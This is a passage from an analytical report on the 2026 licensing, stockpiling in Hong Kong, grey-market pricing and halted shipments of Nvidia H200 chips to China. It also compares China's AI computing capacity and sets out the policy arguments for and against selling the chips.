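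The committee said companies had asked to send 3.4 million chips to China. This is the closest figure to an official measure of demand, and it makes the two million seem more plausible than the company-level reports do. But it is not a count of orders, since it includes AMD's chips and could count chips twice if two applications were for the same customer. Nvidia's applications named two companies, Maginfra and New Matrix, that the committee's chairman, Brian Mast, called suspected "smuggling fronts". Neither company replied to CNBC's requests for comment, and Mast did not say whether BIS had approved sales to them. Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at the research firm Bernstein, saw the totals as a sign of restraint, because BIS seemed to have approved about one chip in four.

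None of the approved chips had shipped by the time the records end. The entries are labelled "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026), and Inquisitr gives 11 May as the date of that status.

Little had changed by July. On 14 July Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that H200 exports were "trivial" and that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong, Quaggin reported. Kessler had an interest in playing down the exports to a sceptical committee, but Nvidia's accounts support his description. Its licensed Hopper sales to China came to less than $0.9 billion in the quarter to 26 July. Li (2026), in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*, found that the group of licensed buyers was growing, so the May records probably understate what BIS had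 approved by the summer.

### The first deliveries

ByteDance and Tencent took the first known deliveries in August, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*. Beijing had by then loosened its block, in line with the limited approvals it had been planning in July.

The amounts were small. If three to five internet companies each obtained about 10,000 H200s, the figure given by one of Reuters' sources, the total would be 30,000 to 50,000 chips, worth $0.8 billion to $1.4 billion. For Alibaba or ByteDance, 10,000 chips would be at most a twentieth of the 200,000 that each had reportedly been ready to order.

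Ten thousand H200s fill 1,250 eight-chip servers, which is still enough for serious training work. But a company that had planned its year around 200,000 would have had to find most of its computing elsewhere.

Sales for the quarter come to about 89,000 chips, which is more than these deliveries. The remainder could have gone to smaller buyers, or to Hong Kong. The number of H200s might also be lower, because Nvidia's category, "licensed Hopper data centre products", could include the weaker H20. The price is uncertain too. The same revenue would buy 120,000 H200s at $20,000 each, or 69,000 at $35,000.

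In August, Nvidia told investors that its forecast for the quarter assumed no revenue from China for data-centre computing products. The forecast therefore did not include the $2.4 billion, which made up only 2 percent of Nvidia's total revenue of $115.8 billion.

### Why licensed chips stayed in Hong Kong

US export controls treat Hong Kong as part of China, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's guide to a later rule (*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). An H200 therefore needs a US licence to go there. Beijing's import approval matters only when a chip crosses from Hong Kong into the mainland, so a chip with a US licence but no Chinese approval could reach Hong Kong but not enter the mainland.

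About 600,000 H200s were in that position by 6 November, according to two people cited in the Reuters story that AsiaOne carried. Chinese ministries, Nvidia and the main buyers did not respond to requests for comment.

Storing the chips in Hong Kong made some sense because Beijing let companies use H200s there, and chips in a local warehouse could reach a mainland data centre within days of an approval. Whoever moved them may also have wanted to use the American licences soon, since Washington could withdraw them.

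Buyers could run few of the chips in Hong Kong because it was short of power. Six hundred thousand H200s would fill 75,000 eight-chip servers. At a maximum of 10.2 kilowatts each, the servers would draw about 765 megawatts before cooling, which is the output of a large power station unit.

Some chips got through without approval. Three people told Reuters that small quantities had travelled through intermediaries and indirect routes, but none said how many.

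### Six hundred thousand chips and $2.4 billion

The available figures for the year count different things, and two of them are hard to reconcile:

| What the figure counts | Chips | Share of two million |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia and AMD chips in licence applications, December 2025 to May 2026 | 3.4 million | 170% |
| H200s licensed in the same period, by Mark's count | 579,868 | 29% |
| H200s reportedly in Hong Kong, early November | about 600,000 | 30% |
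| Licensed Hopper sales in the quarter to 25 October, at $27,000 per chip | about 89,000 | 4% |
| H200s obtained by each of several large internet companies | about 10,000 | 0.5% |

If Nvidia had sold the chips in Hong Kong at $27,000 each, it would have earned about $16 billion, nearly seven times what it reported for licensed Hopper products in the quarter. Price, timing and ownership could each in principle explain the gap.

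A low price cannot explain how $2.4 billion would cover 600,000 chips, because Nvidia would have had to sell them for $4,000 each. Its costs were probably around $6,750 per chip, and Chinese buyers were paying many times that on the unofficial market.

Timing is not a much better explanation. Nvidia would normally count the revenue on delivery, and its quarter closed twelve days before Reuters reported the stockpile. A sale of $14 billion or more in those twelve days would have been extraordinary, and Nvidia would have had every reason to include it in its forecast for the next quarter, but that forecast left out China. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the August forecast also left out China, and $2.4 billion in revenue from China followed. Nvidia would also have had to wait to count the revenue if its contracts let buyers refuse the chips until Beijing approved them, but no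 source has described such terms for the Hong Kong chips.

Nvidia may still have owned the chips it moved to Hong Kong. The numbers fit fairly well, since it would have had 580,000 to 610,000 H200s left if it began the year with 700,000 and sold between 90,000 and 120,000. Nvidia's profit margins are also consistent with this. Six hundred thousand chips would have cost it about $4 billion to make, and writing them off would have cut its gross margin for the quarter by about 3.5 percentage points. The margin fell by only 0.2 points, to 74.8 percent. So if Nvidia owned the chips, it still expected on 25 October to sell most of them somewhere.

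But this explanation is hard to reconcile with the 25 percent tariff. On 600,000 chips, the tariff could come to another $4 billion, a lot to spend on goods without a committed buyer or Beijing's permission to deliver them. The explanation also fits poorly with Kessler's testimony. If only a very small quantity had reached Hong Kong by 14 July, almost the whole stockpile must have arrived in the next sixteen weeks, at more than 35,000 chips a week. Nvidia later referred to "the limited shipments we made under the H200 program", which would be an odd way to describe shipments on that scale.

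Other companies could have owned the chips. Nvidia sells through server makers, many of them Taiwanese, and might record such a sale under the server maker's country. Inquisitr reports that customers in China and Hong Kong supplied about 9.5 percent of Nvidia's revenue in the quarter, or $11 billion, much more than the licensed Hopper sales. Most of that was presumably for other products, but even all of it would have paid for only about 407,000 H200s.

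The stockpile may also have been smaller than 600,000. That figure comes from two unnamed people and is very close to the number of H200s that, by Mark's count, BIS had licensed. Nearly every licensed chip may have gone to Hong Kong, or the sources may have been passing on the licensed total rather than a count of the chips in the warehouses. None of these explanations is confirmed, but the likeliest seems to be that Nvidia still owned most of the chips, together with some overcounting.

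### The October price

By the end of October, someone in mainland China was offering an eight-chip H200 server for more than 6 million yuan, about three times the price a year earlier, one person told Reuters. The price rose even though US rules, which had banned such purchases from Nvidia a year earlier, now allowed them with a licence. Legal sales should have pushed the unofficial price down, so the rise fits with how few chips had crossed the border.

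A documented purchase is consistent with this. On 21 October, a Chinese university's procurement notice listed two H200 cards at 437,350 yuan each, according to EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026). That is more than twice Nvidia's reported December 2025 price to Chinese customers of about 187,500 yuan per chip in modules of eight, though single cards and modules are different products. The server offer equals 750,000 yuan per chip, but a server also contains processors, ordinary memory and networking equipment.

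These prices are good evidence that some Chinese buyers still wanted H200s badly and could not get them through official channels, but they are a poor measure of how many chips buyers wanted. A few desperate customers can drive up the price in a thin market, and a company willing to buy 200,000 chips at $27,000 each might want far fewer at four times that price.

Several other things could have raised the price:

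- Memory was scarce worldwide in 2026, and a server needs a lot of it besides what is inside the H200.
- Intermediaries charge for the risk of losing a shipment or facing prosecution, and that risk may have grown as both governments paid more attention to smuggling.
- Demand for AI computing had grown since the previous autumn, so the October price reflects what companies wanted then and not what they had wanted when Reuters reported the two million orders.
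- The 6 million yuan was an asking price from a single source, and EconoTimes notes that it does not confirm a sale.

The shortage extended to advanced Nvidia chips in general. The same source said that servers with Blackwell chips were on offer for more than 20 million yuan. That is over three times the H200 price for a little more than twice the FP8 speed. The large orders for the RTX Pro 5500 that month also suggest a wider shortage.

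### Nvidia stops shipping

Colette Kress announced the halt on Nvidia's earnings call of 17 November. She had become interim chief executive after Jensen Huang resigned the week before. After giving the $2.4 billion figure, she said that Nvidia's forecast included no licensed Hopper products and that the company was "no longer shipping" them to China. Reuters reported that she did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent. The purchase orders Huang had announced in March now had no delivery date.

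Beijing's restrictions are the obvious explanation, but something else probably affected the timing too. Patrick Moorhead of the research firm Moor Insights & Strategy told CNBC that sales had been limited because Beijing had not authorised imports, according to Inquisitr. With hundreds of thousands of chips apparently waiting in Hong Kong, there was little point in sending more. But Beijing had been blocking large imports since January, and Nvidia's sales had still risen in the most recent quarter.

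By November, politics in Washington had turned against the sales, and Nvidia had lost the executive who had lobbied for them. Its new chair, Harvey Jones, said the board recognised that "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace", according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). Stopping also cost Nvidia little, because the sales made up about a fiftieth of its revenue and carried a 25 percent tariff that it could not pass on. The sales also exposed the company to questions about every Chinese customer. It is not known which of these reasons mattered most to the board.

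Nvidia spokesperson John Rizzo defended the company's earlier actions, telling CNBC that licensing had taken more than half a year and that the approvals came with "strict conditions and limited volumes".

### New US rules and questions from Congress

In the same week, the US government tightened its controls on a different route to American chips. Chinese companies had been able to rent the chips in data centres outside China instead of importing them. On 15 November, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced a rule against this. BIS filed the text for public inspection on 16 November, and the rule took effect on 19 November.

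The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) makes two main changes that affect Chinese buyers. First, an exporter needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the exporter knows that the centre will provide a "significant" amount of computing to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under US arms embargoes. Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as a combined total processing performance (TPP) of 12 million. Each H200 has a TPP of 15,832, so about 758 of them, or 95 eight-chip servers, would reach the threshold. Data centres that share work across a network count together, which makes it harder to stay below the limit by splitting up the chips.

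Exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence unless the buyer or its parent company is headquartered in the United States. BIS considers the risk of diversion in those countries higher than normal.

Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that picks products or videos for users. This exemption could help Alibaba and ByteDance a lot, though not with training large language models.

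BIS's summary of the rule does not mention the January policy for H200 exports to China, and the administration showed no sign of abandoning that policy. Within two days of the committee releasing the licence records, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that older Nvidia chips needed no further restrictions, according to ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026). So the government left the licensed route open just after Nvidia had stopped using it, while making the overseas alternative harder. The rule made H200s in China more valuable to Chinese companies but gave them no new way to get any.

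House investigators held private interviews from 1 to 3 December about Nvidia's H200 and H20 shipments, according to EconoTimes' *Meeks Says Nvidia’s Advanced-Chip Sales to China Face More Scrutiny in 2027* (2026). In the same article, Gregory Meeks, the top Democrat on the Foreign Affairs Committee, said Huang and Nvidia's general counsel would face more questions. Semblen's *Lutnick to testify publicly on Nvidia chip exports* reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had agreed to testify in public before the Senate Banking Committee on 17 December. His department holds the export records for every licensed shipment, so he could say how many H200s left the United States for Hong Kong.

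## How much computing capacity was at stake, and should it have been sold?

CNAS estimated in January 2026 that China would make AI chips that year with the combined computing power of 390,000 H200s. Two million H200s would provide about five times as much computing power, and the 850,000 that CNAS thought the US volume cap would allow would provide a little over twice as much. A later estimate of Chinese production is more than double CNAS's, which would make the H200s a smaller addition relative to China's own supply, but still a large one.

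### China's own output in 2026

CNAS averaged two forecasts of Huawei's production. The research firm SemiAnalysis expected Huawei to make 300,000 Ascend 910Cs and thought a shortage of HBM would keep it from making more. SemiAnalysis assumed that Huawei would use all the HBM it could get, so CNAS treated the figure as an estimate for all of China. Bloomberg expected 600,000 910Cs and 100,000 of a newer chip, the 910D.

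CNAS then converted these into H200-equivalents by total processing performance, assuming that the 910D would match the H100. (The H100 and H200 have the same processor, so "H100-equivalents" and "H200-equivalents" are the same amount of computing.) If a 910C has about 76 percent of an H200's processing power, as IFP's comparison implies, the sums are:

- **SemiAnalysis:** 300,000 × 0.76 = 228,000
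- **Bloomberg:** 600,000 × 0.76 + 100,000 = 556,000
- **Average:** about 390,000

CNAS warned that production could be much higher if China overcame its shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Processors were not the obstacle. SemiAnalysis thought SMIC, China's leading chip foundry, could make tens of millions of Ascend processors a year if it gave them all its advanced capacity.

Huawei partly got around the shortage. Epoch AI later estimated that Huawei would make 1.5 million chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s. Half of them are a new model, the Ascend 950PR, which probably uses slower memory that China can make in quantity. Another 430,000 are 910Cs with foreign HBM that Huawei stockpiled before US controls took effect or obtained through smugglers. Only about 240,000 use Chinese HBM, and even that estimate may be too high. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships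 HBM* (Downing, 2026) reported in late November that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume.

Epoch AI's figure covers only Huawei, which Epoch estimates accounts for about 80 percent of Chinese AI computing production. That would make the national total equivalent to around 1.1 million H200s a year. At that rate, 850,000 H200s would equal about nine months of Chinese output, and two million would equal almost two years.

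The Chinese chips are still weaker than these comparisons suggest. The 950PR has a third of the H200's memory bandwidth, and Huawei designed it for the first stage of inference, when a model processes the user's prompt. The 910C also performs worse in practice than its specifications suggest. According to McGuire, DeepSeek's researchers found that it performs 60 percent as well as an H100. Using that figure instead of 76 percent would lower CNAS's estimate to about 320,000.

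Part of the 2026 output also depended on a stockpile of foreign HBM, which Epoch AI expects to run out during the year. It thinks Huawei could make around one million H100-equivalents a year by 2028 using only Chinese HBM. Two million H200s would therefore have matched about two years of Huawei's production, even at the 2028 rate.

### How large the orders were

CNAS also compared the chips the cap would allow with American computing capacity and found that they came to about twice the capacity of the world's largest data centre and nearly as much as OpenAI had in use worldwide at the end of 2025. *Regulations and implications of selling NVIDIA’s H200 chips to China* (Lewis, 2026) gives the underlying figures as 470,000 H200-equivalents for the data centre and 1.1 million for OpenAI. The data-centre figure is announced capacity. McGuire put the largest data centre running in December 2025,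 xAI's Colossus in Memphis, at about 275,000.

The OpenAI comparison is between a whole country's purchases and one company's computers. Under the American limit of 75,000 H200s per buyer, no Chinese company could have bought more than about 7 percent of the computing capacity OpenAI had.

A fairer benchmark is the computing power China already had. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates the total from all sources at 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent confidence range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million. Chinese chipmakers supplied about 900,000 of these. Companies had legally bought another 460,000 from abroad, smugglers had brought in about 450,000, and Chinese companies rented just over a million in other countries. The smuggled total could well be higher. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a median estimate of 660,000 through 2025, with a range of 290,000 to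 1.6 million.

ChinaTalk published a second estimate, based on the work China's AI systems do, that also came to 2.8 million. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the second author assumed that only 20 percent of China's chips were working at any moment. Assuming 30 percent would have given 1.9 million, and 10 percent would have given 5.6 million. A reader of the first article pointed to a figure from a Chinese government speech, 1.59 million petaFLOPS of AI computing in the country at the end of 2025. If that figure is for 16-bit calculations, it equals about 1.6 million H100s, close to ChinaTalk's total of 1.8 million for chips inside China.

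| Benchmark | H200-equivalents | 850,000 H200s would be | 2 million H200s would be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese output in 2026 (CNAS) | 390,000 | 2.2 times | 5.1 times |
| Huawei's output in 2026 (Epoch AI) | 880,000 | 97% | 2.3 times |
| Largest data centre, announced by December 2025 | 470,000 | 1.8 times | 4.3 times |
| OpenAI, October 2025 | 1.1 million | 77% | 1.8 times |
| All computing available to China (ChinaTalk) | 2.8 million | 30% | 71% |
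| Nvidia's output in 2026 (Epoch AI) | 23 million | 4% | 9% |

Two million H200s would have more than doubled the AI computing power physically in China. The effect on training could have been even greater. ChinaTalk's second article estimates that China had plenty of chips for inference but only about 128,000 H100-equivalents dedicated to training, because training needs the best chips. That estimate depends on guesses about how many models each lab trains and how long its clusters run. But even if it is several times too low, 850,000 H200s would have been a very large addition.

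### The power they would have needed

At 700 watts each, two million H200s would draw 1.4 gigawatts, not counting the rest of the server. The chips would fill 250,000 eight-chip servers, which would draw 2.55 gigawatts at a maximum of 10.2 kilowatts each. If cooling and other equipment added 20 to 30 percent, the total would be a little over 3 gigawatts. Servers for 850,000 chips would draw about 1.1 gigawatts before cooling.

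In January 2026 the world's AI chips needed over 10 gigawatts, roughly twice what New York City uses, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. The servers for two million H200s would therefore have used about half as much electricity as the city. Mainland China could probably have supplied that much. McGuire, who opposed the sales, lists electricity generation among the areas where China equals or surpasses the United States.

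### The case against selling

Opponents argue that computing power is the one important ingredient of AI that China lacks. McGuire writes that China matches or beats the United States in data, research talent, algorithms and electricity. DeepSeek has repeatedly called access to computing its biggest constraint, most recently in a December 2025 technical paper. The computing used to train a leading model has grown about fourfold a year since 2018, much faster than Huawei can expand production. Selling H200s would relieve a shortage that China could not soon fix on its own. CNAS thought the number of chips allowed under the cap was enough to train models at least as good as the best American ones of the time.

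CNAS noted that American computing capacity had been growing about threefold a year, so the American lead would still widen if exports to China stayed fixed. But exports might not stay fixed, because CNAS expected chipmakers to use H200 sales as an opening to seek approval for Blackwell sales. A wider American lead also wouldn't stop China from going ahead with a cyberattack or weapons project once it had enough computing for it.

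The second argument is that nobody can keep the chips from China's military. CNAS cites a study by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which examined organisations that had won several AI contracts from the Chinese military. Nearly three-quarters were civilian firms that reported no state ownership. A rule that bars military users would miss most of these suppliers.

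Michael Kratsios replied to Congress that China already had chips that could do such work. His reply is reasonable for projects that need a few thousand chips. Smugglers have brought in many times that number, so refusing to sell H200s would hardly affect those projects. The reply is weaker for large general-purpose models, which the military can use once a civilian company has built them. Training these models takes far more computing, so the number of chips sold matters a lot.

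### The case for selling

Nvidia argues that a ban loses the United States an important market and gives it to Huawei. Jensen Huang said in October 2025 that the company had gone "from 95% market share to 0%" in China. He also said that about half the world's AI researchers are in China and that it was a mistake not to have them build on American technology (Fortune, 2025).

Huang developed the point in an April 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He feared that a company like DeepSeek would design its models for Huawei's chips first. If the best open models ran best on Huawei hardware, users in other countries would have a reason to buy it too. He called that "a horrible outcome for our nation", according to Ray Data Co's *dwarkesh jensen case for chips china transcript* (2026).

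Patel doubted that selling chips would keep Chinese customers, since Tesla and Apple had sold electric cars and phones in China without locking buyers in. According to Ray Data Co's *Jensen Huang Fires Back on China Chip Ban* (2026), Huang answered that computing is different because software ties users to a type of chip, as it has with the x86 and ARM processors in most computers and phones.

Epoch AI's analysis gives Huang's worry some support. Part of Nvidia's advantage comes from demanding customers, whose work exposes faults in its software that Nvidia then fixes. If a shortage of Nvidia chips forced Chinese labs to use CANN, Huawei's equivalent of Nvidia's CUDA, they could help Huawei improve it in the same way. But CANN is still far behind CUDA. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, it could not complete a training run even after Huawei sent engineers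 to help, so it went back to Nvidia.

Nvidia also claims that closing the Chinese market to its chips funds Huawei. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China’s AI chip crown in 2026* cites a Financial Times report that Huawei expected $12 billion in AI chip revenue in 2026, up from $7.5 billion. Two million H200s would have cost $54 billion, more than four times Huawei's expected revenue.

The main objection is that memory supply, not demand, limited Huawei's sales. If Nvidia had sold China a few hundred thousand H200s, Huawei could probably still have sold every chip it made, and Chinese labs would have had both companies' chips. To take much business from Huawei, Nvidia would have had to sell far more, perhaps the full two million, and the opponents' concerns are most serious at that volume. The limited sales that Washington approved are therefore hard to justify as a way of holding Huawei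 back.

H200s could still have hurt Huawei by lowering prices. In September 2026, Huawei was quoting more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,000) for its Ascend 950DT, 20 to 50 percent more than two months earlier, two people told Reuters (China Economic Review, *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits*, 2026). An H200 at $27,000 does twice as many FP8 calculations per second, or about 2.7 times as many per dollar. Huawei could hardly have charged so much if its customers could freely buy H200s. But some of the price increase covered the higher cost of memory, so it is unclear how much extra profit Huawei made.

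### The case in Beijing for keeping them out

Supporters of restriction in China argue that Chinese chipmakers need the developers Nvidia wants to keep, which is nearly the same argument Huang makes for selling to China. They also fear that the United States will cut off supply again. CNAS adds that informal limits let Beijing keep demand for Huawei's chips growing and stop American imports once it no longer needs them.

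The obvious objection to refusing H200s is that it slows Chinese labs in a fast-moving field for the sake of an independence China has not yet achieved. Epoch AI estimates that a third of Huawei's 2026 chips contain stockpiled or smuggled foreign memory. A company that buys an Ascend instead of an H200 may therefore still depend on foreign suppliers, though less visibly.

Beijing's July plan to admit a few H200s for training only was a compromise. It allowed imports for training, where Tom's Hardware considers Chinese chips uncompetitive, and kept most of the market for domestic suppliers, whose chips it considers competitive in inference. But the labs doing the most advanced work would keep writing their training software for Nvidia chips.

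### How the arguments held up in 2026

**Beijing's limits on purchases** weaken the case for Nvidia's plan to keep China on American technology, because Nvidia cannot keep customers whose government will not let them buy. In December 2025 McGuire thought China's refusal of the H20 was "almost certainly a negotiating tactic". By November 2026 Beijing had held back most H200s for almost a year, during a shortage, without getting permission to buy Blackwell chips. Bargaining may have played a part, but in Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026), Georgetown researcher Jacob Feldgoise offers the simpler explanation that Beijing would rather build demand for its own chips.

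China's decision to block H200 sales supports Nvidia's premise that large sales would harm Chinese chipmakers. Officials evidently believed this, or they would have had less reason to block the sales. The decision is also some evidence against opponents' claim that computing is China's most serious shortage, though the government may just have been willing to let its AI companies suffer from the shortage.

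**The growth of domestic chips** is harder to interpret. In May, Huang said that Nvidia had "largely conceded" the market to Huawei (eWeek, *Jensen Huang*, 2026). *China's Aggressive Push for High-End AI Chip Autonomy* (TrendForce, 2026) projected in August that Chinese suppliers would take nearly 90 percent of the country's high-end AI chip market that year. By October, Huawei's Eric Xu was saying that Ascend chips outsold Nvidia's in China (ServerNews, *Глава Huawei*, 2026).

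Huang had predicted this, but a high share is expected when both governments keep the main competitor out, and it does not show that Huawei makes enough chips or good ones. Epoch AI estimates Huawei's 2026 output at less than 4 percent of Nvidia's, measured in computing power, and expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind until at least 2030.

Huawei seems to be moving faster than it planned. In September it brought the training version of its Ascend 960 forward by three quarters, according to *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026). The 960, the first Huawei chip due to match the H200, could therefore arrive in early 2027 instead of late that year. Huawei also admitted that it could not make enough chips to meet demand. It is unclear whether it would have moved more slowly if Chinese companies had received their H200s.

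**The shortage** of computing in China strengthens the case against sales. In June TrendForce's *2026 China AI Chip Industry* described a widening gap between China's demand for computing and its supply. Huawei's price rises and the very high prices for H200 servers on the unofficial market are also signs of a shortage. Epoch AI notes that Chinese labs still choose Nvidia hardware when they can get it, so more H200s would have been useful to them. The roughly 89,000 that Nvidia appears to have sold in its best quarter add only about 3 percent to ChinaTalk's estimate of China's total computing, but they equal about 70 percent of its estimate for dedicated training chips.

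**The supply proved unreliable**, as supporters of restriction in Beijing had warned, when Nvidia stopped shipping in November. The halt is imperfect evidence for their view, because Beijing's own refusals helped cause it by making the trade less worthwhile for Nvidia. But Washington also tightened its rules on overseas data centres that week, with no obvious connection to Chinese policy.

**Access to chips abroad** weakens both sides' arguments in the United States. Opponents wanted to deny China advanced computing, but Chinese companies were renting it. The Shanghai start-up INF Tech, for example, was using around 2,300 advanced chips remotely, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Carnegie Endowment (2026). ChinaTalk's estimate of a million H100-equivalents abroad exceeds the number of H200s the US cap would have allowed. The largest uncertainty in that estimate is ByteDance's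 cluster with the American company Oracle in Johor, Malaysia.

ChinaTalk doubted that Chinese labs could use these chips for large training runs, because sending data over such a distance causes delays. Technopolis News reports that every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, but does not describe the signs. An export lawyer quoted in the article thinks this training may have happened outside China. If the report is right, the best Chinese labs were already training on better chips than the H200.

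Nvidia had not lost China's developers as completely as "0%" suggests, because engineers in Shanghai who rent Nvidia chips in Malaysia still write their programs for CUDA. Legislators complained about this arrangement, which Representative Michael Lawler said let China "access our tech through the cloud" (Tang, 2026, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*). The November rule is meant to end these rentals, and if it works, it will also push those engineers towards Huawei. According to Technopolis News, the investment bank Jefferies forecast that the rule could cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion in the following year, which is about what two million H200s would have cost.
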